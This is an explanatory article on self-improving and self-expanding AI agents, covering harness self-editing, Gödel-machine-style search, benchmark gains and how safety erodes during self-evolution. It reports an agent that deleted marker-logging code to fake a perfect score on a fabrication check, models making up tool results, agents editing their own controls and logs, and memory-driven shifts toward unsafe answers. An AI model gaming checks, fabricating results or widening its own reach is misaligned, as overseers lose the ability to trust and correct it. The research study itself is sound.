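# Self-Improving and Self-Expanding AI Agents in Production: Capability Gains and the Difficulty of Oversight

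## What it means for a deployed agent to improve or extend itself

An AI agent is a language model combined with memory, tools and a workflow that let it carry out a task in several steps. Many agents change only when their developers release a new version, but others change while they are in use. A *self-improving agent* uses its own experience to make lasting changes to itself by storing lessons, rewriting its instructions, building tools or generating data to retrain its model. A *self-expanding agent* extends its reach by adding tools, permissions, helper agents, copies of itself or computing power.

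The difference is easy to see in an agent with a narrow job. A company could run one that reads alerts from its servers and reports the likely cause of each. When the web shop starts returning errors, the agent pulls the logs, compares their timing with the latest software release, and tells the engineer on duty that the release has probably used up the database's connections.

The fixed version of this agent handles its thousandth alert with the same instructions, tools and access as its first. The self-improving version records what it learns. For example, after blaming the database three times for faults that engineers then trace to an expired security certificate, it adds a line to its own procedure telling later runs to check certificates first. The self-expanding version also acquires new resources. It installs a connector to the payment provider's logs, obtains a password for them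 and starts four helper agents to search in parallel. Some weeks later, it gets permission to restart servers, so it can act on faults as well as report them.

Commercial products already do much of this, though the capabilities are not as neatly combined. Microsoft's Azure Copilot Observability Agent investigates alerts and points engineers toward the probable cause, but it won't restart a resource or change a configuration, according to GeekWire's report on its general release. The DevOps Agent from AWS, Amazon's cloud division, does similar investigations and, according to AWS's *Learned Skills*, writes files of advice that it loads at the start of each later task. Microsoft also runs the Azure SRE Agent (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running), which handles tens of thousands of investigations a week. sanchitmehta's *The Agent that investigates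 itself* (2026), a post on a Microsoft blog, describes one in which the agent started several helper agents at once, searched logs and read its own source code.

### The parts that can change

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) divides an agent into four changeable parts: model, memory, tools and workflow. In the alert agent, the model is the trained network that reads a log and produces a guess about it. Memory holds text kept after an alert is handled, such as notes on past faults. Tools are the functions the model can call, such as a log search or a query for recent releases. The workflow sets the order of the steps and, if several agents share the job, which agent hands work to which.

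Engineers call everything around the model the *harness*. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) counts prompts, memory and tools as part of the harness, along with the sandbox that confines the agent, the permission checks, the approval steps and the activity logs. An agent allowed to change its whole harness could therefore edit the controls that restrain it and the logs that record its activity.

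How easily people can undo a change depends on where it is made. Harness changes are generally quicker and easier to reverse, while retraining is slower, more expensive and broader in its effects, as Ren, Chen and colleagues observe in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). An engineer can read a note about certificates and delete it. If the same lesson is trained into the model, there is no separate text to remove, though an operator who kept the earlier weights (the numbers that training sets) can restore the full set.

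Lessons often take the form of a *skill*, a saved procedure in text or code that the agent can reuse on later tasks. Some skills, such as a routine for tracing a slow request, act on the task. Ren and colleagues also describe skills that act on the agent, such as a routine for rewriting the agent's prompt. The agent stores that routine with everything else it can rewrite, so the routine may also change later.

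### How an update happens

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into execution, feedback, candidate updates, selection and commitment. During execution, the alert agent works through an alert and records what it looked up and what it concluded. Then it receives feedback. An engineer may reply that the cause was a certificate, an automatic test may confirm the diagnosis, or the model may grade its own report. These signals differ a good deal in value. For example, an engineer who clicks "helpful" has rated the report without verifying the cause.

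The agent proposes changes based on the record and the feedback. It could save a note about this one incident or adopt a rule to check certificates first. It could also adopt a rule to skip the database checks for the web shop, which would have saved time on every recent alert but would hide the next real database failure.

The next step is to select among these candidates or make no change. Chen and colleagues distinguish between an estimate of how useful a candidate is and the evidence of safety and authorization it needs before it takes effect. For example, a rule's success on one alert is evidence that it is useful, but does not authorize its use on all later alerts. An *acceptance test* is the check that a proposed change must pass before it takes effect. Commitment writes the chosen change into the agent, so that later runs inherit it.

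AWS's product runs part of this cycle on a schedule. Every 30 investigations, the agent reviews its past tool calls, collects the techniques that worked and the errors that recurred, and regenerates a file of best practices. Where it has live access to the customer's systems, it checks the patterns against them, words the unconfirmed ones cautiously and leaves out any it disproves. The file is active by default, and staff can switch it off only after it has taken effect.

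Shao and colleagues compress the loop into one line, close to a formula in Gao, Geng and colleagues' *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025):

$$\theta' = f(\theta, \tau, r)$$

$\theta$ (theta) stands for the agent's four parts before the update and $\theta'$ for those parts after it. The trajectory $\tau$ (tau) is the sequence of states and actions in one task, $(s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots, s_k)$, such as an alert arriving, the agent searching the logs, results coming back, and so on until the report. The feedback is $r$. The "evolution function" $f$ covers proposing, selecting and committing changes, and may alter one or more of the four parts. If it selects no change, $\theta'$ equals $\theta$.

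Over a series of alerts the formula becomes $\theta_{i+1} = f(\theta_i, \tau_i, r_i)$. By the hundredth alert, the agent carries the effects of ninety-nine earlier ones, and a bad rule from the tenth may have influenced many of the trajectories since. Designers usually look for an $f$ that maximizes total utility, $\sum_i u(\tau_i, r_i)$, where $u$ typically measures performance and includes safety only if someone adds it. This is one way to get *misevolution*, Shao and colleagues' term for harmful or unintended change that arises from the agent's own improvement process, without an attacker. In their example, a customer-service agent learns to associate refunds with good ratings and starts offering refunds nobody requested.

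However, parts of $f$ can sit inside $\theta$, as Lin, Deng and colleagues explain in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026). If the alert agent can edit the instructions that determine which lessons it keeps, it can change how it updates itself. In Wei and colleagues' framework, the agent may revise its internal critics but cannot change the final scoring of its work. Engineers have to build this separation into real agents.

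### Which changes count

Much of what looks like learning is lost when the task ends. When the alert agent queries an account it cannot access, gets an error and tries another, the retry is part of what Ren and colleagues call the ephemeral execution state, which an agent typically discards at the end of a task. If the agent instead saves a note that it cannot query this account, the next run starts with that note, and the change is a *persistent update*. AWS's agent records this kind of error in its file of best practices.

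Stored logs are harder to classify. Lin and colleagues exclude agents that simply append every interaction to memory, because no feedback signal guides what they store. Wei and colleagues also hold that appending logs under fixed rules does not revise the harness. For safety, however, it matters whether a later run reads the logs. Shao and colleagues found that showing a model records of past cases, without retraining it, could shift it toward whatever had earned good ratings before. A log that feeds later decisions is therefore better treated as a persistent update, regardless of why it is kept.

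Lasting changes can also come from people. When the company swaps a newer model into the alert agent, the agent has not improved itself. Gao and colleagues distinguish changes driven by engineers, who curate the data and schedule the updates, from changes driven by an agent that learns from its own activity. Many cases fall in between, and the definitions disagree about them. Lin and colleagues require that the agent decide when and what to change without a person approving each step. Wei and colleagues allow human feedback and approval, as long as the system constructs or selects the revisions from its own runs.

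The looser test fits production better. Microsoft, for example, suggests that engineers ask the agent to write up the steps of a good investigation as a troubleshooting guide. The agent drafts, uploads and indexes the guide, then follows it when a similar fault occurs. A person starts the update, but its content comes from the agent's own run. Gao and colleagues describe fully autonomous evolution as an aspiration rather than the current norm.

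Wei and colleagues reserve "self-improvement" for a gain that a comparison has established, and call the process by which an agent changes itself "self-evolution". People usually use the term "self-improving" more loosely, for any agent that has this process, whether or not a particular change helps.

### Capability and authority

An agent's *capability* is what it can do, and its *authority* is what the system around it permits. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) further divides capability into competence and affordance, and distinguishes both from authority. The alert agent has the competence to deal with a fault if it can work out that a restart would clear it, the affordance if its tool list includes a restart command, and the authority only if the cloud platform allows the command. Better diagnosis does not justify wider permission, because an agent with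 an excellent record of identifying causes may still follow a malicious instruction planted in a log.

Production systems can keep an agent's capabilities separate from its permissions. Microsoft gives its agent read access by default, and customers must assign it a role before it can take any action. If a user asks a read-only agent for a restart, the agent must request an administrator's authorization. It can use that permission for that one operation, then returns to its own identity. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for a software layer beneath self-evolving agents, uses a similar principle. The tools and skills available to the model may change, while separately held permissions determine what each operation may access when it runs.

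A single change can be both an improvement and an expansion. Zhang and Zhang describe a coding agent that replaces a local test routine with a skill that uses the network, which refines a procedure but also opens an outside connection. Expansion can also be temporary. Helper agents may exist for only one investigation and still widen what the agent can search during it.

An agent's authority can become outdated even when its model, tools and credentials have not changed. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a trading agent approved to trade autonomously under certain assumptions about volatility and liquidity. If a severe market disruption breaks those assumptions, the agent's authority should shrink, perhaps to smaller positions or to recommendations only.

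### Watching servers and watching the agent

"Monitoring" has two meanings here. The alert agent's *monitoring task* is to watch servers, while a *monitor* is a person, program or model that watches the agent and flags its behaviour. The two roles nearly overlapped at Microsoft, in the investigation where the SRE agent read its own source code. An alert had shown that the agent's use of cached text was falling, and the team asked the agent to find out why. This approach may work for a performance fault, but it would be a poor way to learn whether the agent oversteps its permissions.

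*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute report that draws on interviews with 25 experts, names three oversight activities: auditing a system before deployment, monitoring it during operation and investigating incidents afterwards. For the alert agent, an audit might replay last year's incidents to check its diagnoses and whether it leaves alone the systems it shouldn't touch. A monitor could read its queries and any reasoning the model writes out. If the agent sends engineers after the wrong fault for six hours, someone has to work out which evidence and which stored lesson led to the mistake. Taylor's summary of the report defines oversight as the ability to detect undesired behaviours or properties, but in practice oversight also has to include the means to correct or stop the agent.

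Oversight is simplest when the deployed agent is still the one that passed the audit. Anyone who deploys an agent that changes itself faces two questions. The first is whether self-change adds risk that the task doesn't require. An agent that only has to name likely causes of a problem might do so about as well without rewriting its procedures or gaining permissions. The second is how to weigh the gain in capability against harder oversight. An operations team faces a small version of that choice when it decides whether to leave learned skills switched on, and AI companies whose models help build their successors face a much larger one.

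## How an agent rewrites its own code, and what it gains

Self-improvement is easiest to study in coding agents, because an agent's harness, which defines its tools and workflow, is itself a program. An agent that can repair other software can also edit its own harness. The idea of a program that rewrites itself is older than language models. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines* described one that does so only after proving that the rewrite will help, but nobody can produce such proofs for a practical agent. Instead of requiring a proof, the system in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) changes an agent, runs the new version on programming tasks and records its score.

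### One round of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The system starts with one deliberately simple agent. In the main experiment, this agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools, a command line and an editor that could only show or overwrite whole files. The system then ran 80 rounds, each producing one new agent.

A round begins with the choice of a parent from an archive of earlier agents. If agent $i$ solves a fraction $\alpha_i$ of its test tasks and already has $n_i$ working children, its chance of selection is proportional to

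$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n_i}$$

The first factor favours high scores, and the second favours agents with few children. An agent that solves half its tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. After four children its weight drops to 0.1, about twice that of a childless agent that solves a fifth of its tasks (0.047). Weak agents therefore keep a real chance of becoming parents.

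Next, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's log from a failed task and writes a request for one general improvement. The parent makes this change to its own code, which creates the child. o1 also sees the task's hidden tests, so it could in principle pass on the answers. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and edits by hand and found no sign of this.

The child then attempts ten tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts fifty more, and on SWE-bench the best children attempt another 140. A child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit a codebase, even when it scores below its parent. Only about half the children in the SWE-bench run met this standard. Keeping the lower-scoring children helped, because the best agent's lineage included two dips in performance.

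The agent can edit only its own code. It cannot change the search process, which maintains the archive and selects parents, and the weights of its language model stay fixed. The search process is also code. Zhang and colleagues kept it fixed to save computing power, but they suggest letting agents edit it in future.

### What it gained, and how it cheated

In SWE-bench, an agent tries to resolve real problem reports from open-source software projects, and hidden tests check its repairs. The experiment used SWE-bench Verified, a version that people had screened for solvable tasks. The best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the fifty tasks used in the search, but from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The full-benchmark result is the better guide, because the top score on the fifty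 tasks partly reflects luck and a good fit to those tasks. The SWE-bench figures also come from a subset used in the search.

The improvements were ones an engineer might make. The agent could now view selected lines and replace a single passage of text. It also began attempting a task several times, with a model choosing among the attempts.

These scores are now history. SWE-bench has worn out as a measure, partly because its public tasks have probably entered models' training data. By November 2025, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Live-SWE-agent*, could report 74.2% for a plain command-line agent running on Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison runs have aged better, because they show which parts of the loop mattered:

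| Version of the loop | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Top scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

A fixed agent that edited other agents achieved 19 of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench. Letting improved agents do the editing added the other 11. Without the archive, almost all of the gain disappeared.

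However, the comparison did not hold spending equal. A full SWE-bench run cost about $22,000 and took two weeks, while the runs without an archive or without self-editing cost about $10,000 each, so some of the 11 points may come from the extra spending.

In a separate experiment, the loop produced an agent that cheated on its own test. Claude sometimes made up a tool call and its results, such as a list of passing tests that it had never run. To catch this, the researchers added markers to the record of every genuine tool call. If a marker appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a call. One agent reached a perfect score after only two modifications by deleting the code that logged the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone. This left the detector with nothing to find but did not stop the made-up calls. Another agent reduced the made-up calls without cheating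 and scored 1.67 out of 2.

Zhang and colleagues had hidden the scoring functions from the agents, and they saw more cheating when the functions were visible. Hiding the functions did not prevent cheating here because the scorer relied on records that the agent's own code produced.

### What later systems changed

The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that an agent which codes well will also be a good parent. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested this and found only a weak link. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the scores guiding the older system had a correlation of 0.285 with the best results that an agent's descendants later achieved. Their alternative pools an agent's test results with those of all its descendants, a group that biologists call a clade:

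$$\widehat{\text{CMP}}(a) = \frac{\text{successes in } a\text{'s clade}}{\text{successes} + \text{failures in } a\text{'s clade}}$$

CMP stands for clade-metaproductivity, which is how promising an agent's whole family line is. Suppose one agent passes 6 of 10 tasks but its children pass only 6 of 20, while another passes 4 of 10 and its children pass 14 of 20. Counting parent and children together, the first family passes 40% and the second 60%, so the second agent is more likely to be chosen as a parent despite its lower score. This estimate had a correlation of 0.778 with later success.

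The Huxley-Gödel Machine also tests agents one task at a time, so it can stop testing a child that keeps failing. Starting from the same 40% score and with the same 800 task attempts, it reached 56.7% and the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 53.3%, a difference of two tasks in sixty. The difference in computing is more persuasive, since the Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 processor-hours and the Darwin Gödel Machine used 1,231.

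Other papers address how to compare candidates. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) examines several agents' runs on the same task before proposing an edit, and *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) ranks agents by having a judge choose between them in pairs.

Xia and colleagues' Live-SWE-agent needs no search beforehand. It starts with only a command line, and after each step a short reminder prompts the model to consider whether a new tool would help. While working on library catalogue software, for example, the agent wrote a script to display MARC files, a format for bibliographic records. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet, tool-building raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 70.6% to 75.4% and added 12 cents to the average cost of a task. The agent discards its tools when the task ends, so this is not a persistent update, though Xia and colleagues propose saving useful tools as skills.

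*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026) describes the fullest version of self-editing so far. A model attempts a batch of tasks, then, still running on the same harness, reads the complete records and rewrites that harness. The starting harness was 49 lines long and had no time limits, output cap or error recovery. Each of five rounds used 60 new tasks from five benchmarks. A revision had to run and stay within a limit on added lines, but it did not have to beat the previous version. Xu introduced the line limit after the harness filled up with patterns that held only for individual tasks in early trials.

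GLM-5.3 gained 5.26 points on separate test tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol gained 4.95. Three independent runs with GPT-5.6 Sol finished within a point of each other. In the first run, the harness grew to 430 lines and acquired features that engineers usually build by hand, such as shortening long outputs, compressing old history and reviewing work before finishing.

### Whether the gains hold on new tasks

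Most of the careful tests find some gain on unfamiliar tasks, though it is often modest. The best agent from the Huxley-Gödel Machine scored 40.1% on problems that its search had never used, against 34.8% for its ancestor. *DarwinX* (2026) froze an evolved harness and then tested it on 41 new command-line tasks. The harness solved 28 with Claude Opus 4.8, up from 25, and 23 with GPT-5.5, up from 20. Three extra tasks in a single attempt is weak evidence, although the increase was the same with both models.

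*HarnessBank* (2026) found larger effects with a smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B. Gains on six benchmarks were statistically significant on tasks not used in the search. *Raven* (2026), which reports the same experiments, gives the two largest gains as 15.4 points on AppWorld and 13.7 on LiveCodeBench. Performance also improved on a seventh benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, but its 26 test tasks were too few for the gain to be statistically significant.

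Gains carry over less reliably to other benchmarks and models. When Xu tested GPT-5.6 Sol's harness on five benchmarks not used in its evolution, the average score rose by about 12.5 points, but most of that gain came from BrowseComp-Plus, and the other four scores barely changed. The Darwin Gödel Machine's results were also uneven. The agent it evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, compared with 14.2% for the original agent. The agent it evolved on Polyglot with OpenAI's o3-mini gained only about one point on that benchmark when the researchers ran it with either of two Claude models. A cap on runaway output probably helps almost everywhere, but a workflow that compensates for one model's habits may not help another model.

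### A newer model, or more attempts

A company that wants a better agent could also buy a better model, and several experiments allow a rough comparison of the two options. The HarnessOpt figures come from Wei and colleagues, who describe HarnessOpt as a system for revising a harness.

| System and test | Starting agent | Same model after self-modification | Starting agent with another model |
|---|---|---|---|
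| Darwin Gödel Machine, SWE-bench subset | 20.0% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 50.0% | 19.0% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |
| Live-SWE-agent, SWE-bench Verified | 65.0% (GPT-5) | 68.4% | 74.2% (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| DarwinX, 41 new tasks | 20 solved (GPT-5.5) | 23 solved | 25 solved (Opus 4.8) |
| HarnessOpt, SpreadsheetBench | 29.9% (GPT-5.4-nano) | 77.6% | 37.4% (GPT-5.5) |

Self-modification helped much more than a stronger model when the starting harness handled its material badly. For example, the original Darwin agent had to overwrite a whole file to change one line, and HarnessOpt's improvements included better spreadsheet previews and output checks. A stronger model helped more when the starting agent already worked reasonably well.

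The gains from the two approaches can also add up. The Darwin system's evolved agent reached 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the Huxley agent's score on unseen problems rose from 40.1% to 48.8% when GPT-5 replaced GPT-5 mini.

A third option is to use a harness that engineers have already built. For the three models that improved in Xu's experiment, the evolved harness finished within about a point of Codex or Claude Code, the commercial harnesses normally used with those models. That is impressive for 49 lines and five rounds of editing, but a company already using one of those products would have gained almost nothing on these tests.

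Giving an agent more attempts at a task can help more than evolving its harness. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) allowed each method five attempts per task on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, and averaged the results over three models. A single attempt with the original harness solved 68.2% of tasks. Making five attempts and letting the model choose the best raised this to 72.3%. Using the five attempts to evolve the harness gave 67.4%, slightly below the single attempt with the original harness.

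The best of five attempts reached 82.0% with access to the tasks' tests. The evolved harness scored 69.7% on one attempt and 79.0% when success on any of five attempts counted. Wang, Zhu and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent benefit of harness evolution comes from trying repeatedly.

This comparison slightly understates the value of self-improvement. A team rarely has a ready-made test for each new job, so it could not pick the best of five attempts as reliably. Repeated attempts also cost five times as much on every future task, whereas a company pays for a better harness once. That advantage only matters if the harness helps on later tasks. Wang, Zhu and colleagues found limited generalisation, but Xu saw the largest gains on held-out tasks from this same benchmark. The two experiments used different models, starting harnesses and training tasks, so they don't settle the question.

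Results were much better on long games. At equal budgets, an agent that could revise its harness for each game beat repeated refinement with a fixed harness by 80% on ARC-AGI-3 and by 11% on the EdgeBench games. These games have unfamiliar rules, leave plenty of room to improve, and give detailed feedback during play.

### Why the gains depend on a checker

All the successful loops above have some external way to tell good work from bad. This is unusually easy in programming because a test suite gives a clear result and can be run repeatedly. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's largest search, for example, used 8,000 task evaluations. Editing a harness is also a coding task, so a coding benchmark measures some of the skill that self-improvement needs. But the benchmark misses a good deal of that skill, since an agent's score is only weakly related to its descendants' success.

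Without a checker, a strong model can make itself worse. In the experiment by Wang, Zhu and colleagues, GPT-5.4's score fell from 75.3% to 69.7% when it revised its harness using only its own judgement. Early mistakes can compound from one revision to the next.

Jiang (2026), in *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents*, explains the pattern by how many trials an agent can run and how accurately feedback reflects success. Reasoning problems suit self-improvement on both counts because a model can easily produce many answers and compare them. Robot arms are harder to improve because each trial takes time and the scene has to be reset, and because feedback is less accurate when two different movements may be equally good. Simulation can ease both limits. Jiang's predictions about which methods will carry over between fields still lack tests at matched budgets.

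Self-rewriting programs already depended on outside judgement in the 1980s. Ren and colleagues recount that EURISKO, which rewrote its own problem-solving rules, relied heavily on its user to interpret the results and remove unproductive rules. The alert agent has a similar problem. It can tell at once whether a log query ran, but it has no ready-made test for whether it has found the true cause of an alert.

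### The case for agents that keep improving

An agent's surroundings keep changing after its release. Suppose the web shop moves to a new payment provider with different error messages. A fixed agent keeps applying instructions written for the old provider until someone notices and rewrites them. Engineers can do that for a flagship product, but hardly for every company's particular mix of software. The agent wrote a viewer for library catalogue files when it needed one, a tool that nobody planning a general coding agent would have thought to include.

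Wei and colleagues add a practical reason to adapt the harness: a company can do it even when it can reach the model only through the vendor's interface. In Xu's second experiment, two harnesses that had evolved on the first five benchmarks went through two more rounds on Claw-Eval, a benchmark from a new domain. Scores on its multimodal tasks, including image-based ones, rose by 10.42 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 16.98 for GLM-5.3-Flash, mainly because the agents changed how they viewed images.

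Saved tools can also quickly make up for the work of building them. In a simulated office job that Wei and colleagues describe, an agent built tools for processing regional spreadsheets. The first task took 55% longer, but savings began with the second, and after five tasks the agent had used about 110,000 fewer tokens (the units of text that a model processes) than the version without saved tools. The demonstration was small and had no repeated runs, and its two sets of cost figures differ slightly.

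Perhaps the best argument is that stronger models are better at improving themselves. Xia and colleagues found that on a sample of 50 problems, tool-building raised Claude 4.5 Sonnet's score from 62% to 76%, while GPT-5-Nano got stuck in loops and fell from 44% to 14%. In Xu's experiment, too, the weaker model of each family benefited less, and GPT-5.6 Luna ended up below its starting score. If this pattern continues, each new model will gain more from the same self-improvement process, and companies will be able to use computing power to do work that now takes skilled engineers months. Zhang and colleagues also hope to use the process to improve safety, by rewarding agents for becoming more transparent or reliable. Their first attempt, the experiment with imaginary tool calls, produced both a partial repair and the agent that deleted the markers.

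Better models, however, need less help from their harness, as the high scores of plain command-line agents show. Zhang and colleagues accept this for current coding benchmarks but argue that a model cannot take over everything the harness does, such as external memory and parallel workflows.

Most of this evidence also comes from agents that improved in a laboratory and stopped changing before the final test. A company could get the same benefit by running the search offline, testing the result, releasing it as an ordinary software update, and repeating the process when conditions change. Letting the deployed agent commit its own changes between releases adds value only if conditions change faster than the company can repeat that process, and none of these experiments measured how much performance a fixed agent loses between releases.

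## How safety behaviour erodes as an agent learns from its own experience

The coding agents in the last section kept changes that helped them finish programming tasks. A model has habits that task scores do not measure, such as refusing to write malware, asking before it deletes files and avoiding suspicious links. An update that weakens one of these habits can look like an improvement if it raises the task score.

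Shao and colleagues looked for this kind of misevolution in all four parts of an agent that can change. For the model, memory and workflow, they gave existing self-improving systems the same harmful requests before and after self-improvement. The *refusal rate* is the share of these requests that an agent declines, and the *attack success rate* is the share that it carries out. The two rates may not add up to 100%, because an agent may try to comply but produce something useless.

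| Part that changed | Safety measure | Before | After | After a repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model (Absolute-Zero, 7B Base) | Safe answers to harmful requests | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memory (SE-Agent) | Refusals of malware requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow (AFlow) | Refusals of malware requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

All three systems improved at their tasks. SE-Agent, for example, went from solving 46% of 50 SWE-bench problems to 60%. The table omits the tool experiments because they had no "before" measurement.

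### Retraining the model

In Absolute-Zero, a single model invents coding problems, tries to solve them and learns from whether its programs run correctly. Shao and colleagues compared four models trained this way with the Alibaba Qwen2.5 models they started from. On HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, the share of safe answers fell by 4.5 to 7.8 percentage points. Refusals of malware requests fell from 31.3% to 0.6% in one of the two coding models and from 32.5% to 5.0% in the other.

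Safety also fell in the other two self-trained systems, a Llama model trained on planning tasks it had generated and an agent that operates a desktop computer and practises on tasks of rising difficulty. The desktop agent's rate of unsafe completions on 140 risky tasks rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. Before training, it refused to put a horrific picture into a video to frighten viewers, but afterwards it opened an image editor and started work. Its unsafe completions did fall in the scenario involving CAPTCHA tests.

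Harmful training data does not explain the decline. Shao and colleagues examined the problems and solutions that one of the coding models had generated and found ordinary programming exercises. They then trained the same starting model to imitate the correct solutions, instead of rewarding it for finding them. Its share of safe answers fell from 70.5% to 52.25%, a larger drop than under the original method, which reduced it to 63.5%.

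A plausible cause is that the same weights produce both code and refusals, so training that improves the code can disturb the refusals. Shao and colleagues add that developers usually apply safety training late, and that further training can easily overwrite it. This second explanation fits two of the four Absolute-Zero models poorly, because they started from Base versions of Qwen2.5, which had not been through that late training and so had less safety behaviour to lose.

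There is also a contrary result. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, tested Qwen2.5 models that had learned mathematics or coding through rewards for checkably correct answers. On five sets of harmful prompts, these models were as safe as before or safer. The paper also gives a theoretical reason. Suppose a model can take several approaches to a prompt, where an approach succeeds with probability $g$ and is safe with probability $s$. Ideal training multiplies the frequency of each approach by $w = e^{g/\beta}$ and rescales, where $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The change in safety then has a limit:

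$$|\text{change in safety}| \le \frac{|\mathrm{Cov}(s, w)|}{\mathbb{E}[w]}$$

For example, take a model that uses two approaches equally often. The first always succeeds and is safe 60% of the time, while the second never succeeds and is safe 80% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, training raises the first approach's share to about 73%, which lowers the overall safety rate from 70% to about 65%. If the two approaches were equally safe, the overall rate would not change.

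This formula treats each prompt separately. Maths training does not reward any answer to a malware request, so the formula predicts no change in how the model answers one. In a real network, however, maths training alters weights that the model also uses to process malware requests, so the experiments are better evidence than the proof.

Absolute-Zero also rewards checkable answers and uses Qwen2.5, yet its models became less safe. Cho and colleagues trained their own models on a fixed set of school maths problems and stopped training early, while Absolute-Zero's models chose their own problems. Nobody has tested which difference matters. Self-training can weaken safety, but the loss does not look inevitable.

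### Storing past experience

An agent can lose safety behaviour without any change to its weights. SE-Agent, running on Qwen3-Coder-480B, spent three rounds on 50 SWE-bench problems and condensed what it learned into written strategies. Shao and colleagues then gave the model 160 requests for malicious code, without and with these strategies. With the strategies, refusals fell from 99.4% to 54.4% and attack success rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The remaining quarter of responses were neither refusals nor successful attacks.

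The notes came with an instruction to use past strategies to help complete the current task. That instruction may account for part of the drop, and the experiment did not test the instruction without the notes.

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a better-controlled test. The agents gathered experience only from harmless web and household tasks and retrieved the three most relevant items at each step. With this experience, attacks succeeded more often against all seven models on all three safety benchmarks. On BrowserART, a set of harmful browser tasks, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 37% of the time without experience and 51% with it. Replacing the experience with equally long additional instructions gave 38%, so the longer prompt did not cause the increase. Retrieving more items made the agents less safe.

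Zhao and colleagues looked for the cause by reading cases in which experience had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In most of them, the agent had retrieved a routine for completing a task, such as opening a container and placing an object inside. An agent that has only done harmless work has many such routines but no examples of when to stop.

Some of the flipped cases are less worrying because the agent became better at carrying out harmful instructions, but not necessarily more willing to do so. It had previously seemed safe because its commands did not work, and it then learned from the stored examples to format them properly. This explains between 18% and 39% of the flipped cases in the household tests, depending on the model, and at most 17% in the browser tests.

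An agent can also learn from its memory to chase good ratings. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with records of three past successes and three past failures that favoured a bad action. None of the seven models gave an unsafe answer without these records. In one of three runs with the records, a model judge marked 39 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 40 answers unsafe, but only 14 of GPT-5's. People who checked the same run disagreed with the judge on at most two answers per model.

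In one medical case, the user had been shot. The records showed that reassurance had earned better ratings than sending people to hospital, and Gemini suggested deep breathing. Claude Sonnet 4 told the user to call emergency services and explained that the low ratings probably came from cases that were not emergencies. The researchers wrote the records to mislead, so these cases show that a capable model may follow a biased history, but not how often such histories arise in real use.

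A smaller experiment tested agents on 30 tasks with broken tools. Giving them plans from past tasks raised the share of tasks in which they made up results from 63.3% to 73.3% for Qwen3-Coder and from 60% to 70% for GPT-4.1. Each increase amounts to only three tasks, so this is weak evidence that memory encourages fabrication.

### Building tools and reusing skills

For tools, Shao and colleagues used 25 pairs of tasks. In one pair, the agent first extracts an archive into a folder and may save its code as a tool. It then receives a second archive that might contain a file path leading outside the folder. An unsafe tool would follow that path and could overwrite system files.

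On average across eight models, the agents handled 65.5% of the second tasks unsafely. The rate ranged from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. Slightly more than half of the failures came from a flaw in the saved tool. In the rest, the tool was sound but the agent left out a check when using it. In a separate hand-made example, an agent built a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer records, then used it on medical records. The tool left in the patients' ages and postcodes, which can be enough to identify someone.

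These results do not establish that the agents became less safe, because the experiment did not include an agent that wrote new code for every task. Such an agent might make many of the same mistakes. However, a flaw in a saved tool recurs each time the agent uses it.

A related test has the same problem. Six models had to package popular GitHub projects as tools, using 371 copies in which the researchers had hidden malicious code. The most cautious model refused only 7.28% of them, but the instructions did not mention security. When the researchers asked for a safety assessment, refusals rose to about 69% for two of the models. These results show poor vetting of outside code, which could happen in any agent that installs tools.

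*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed saved skills from one task to later ones and included agents that did not learn. In one example, a user asks a coding agent to add a Git hook, a script that runs automatically when someone works with a code repository. The hook sends files containing passwords to an outside address, and the user asks the agent to save it as the team's standard. Many tasks later, someone makes a harmless request for the standard hooks in a new copy of the project, and the agent follows its saved skill and leaks the passwords.

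The benchmark has 25 sequences of 21 tasks. Each sequence alternates three malicious tasks with three related harmless ones, and repeats this three times. The benchmark then deletes everything except the skill library and gives the agent three new harmless tasks, so any harm on these tasks must come from saved skills or the agent's ordinary mistakes. Agents that do not learn caused almost no harm on these last tasks.

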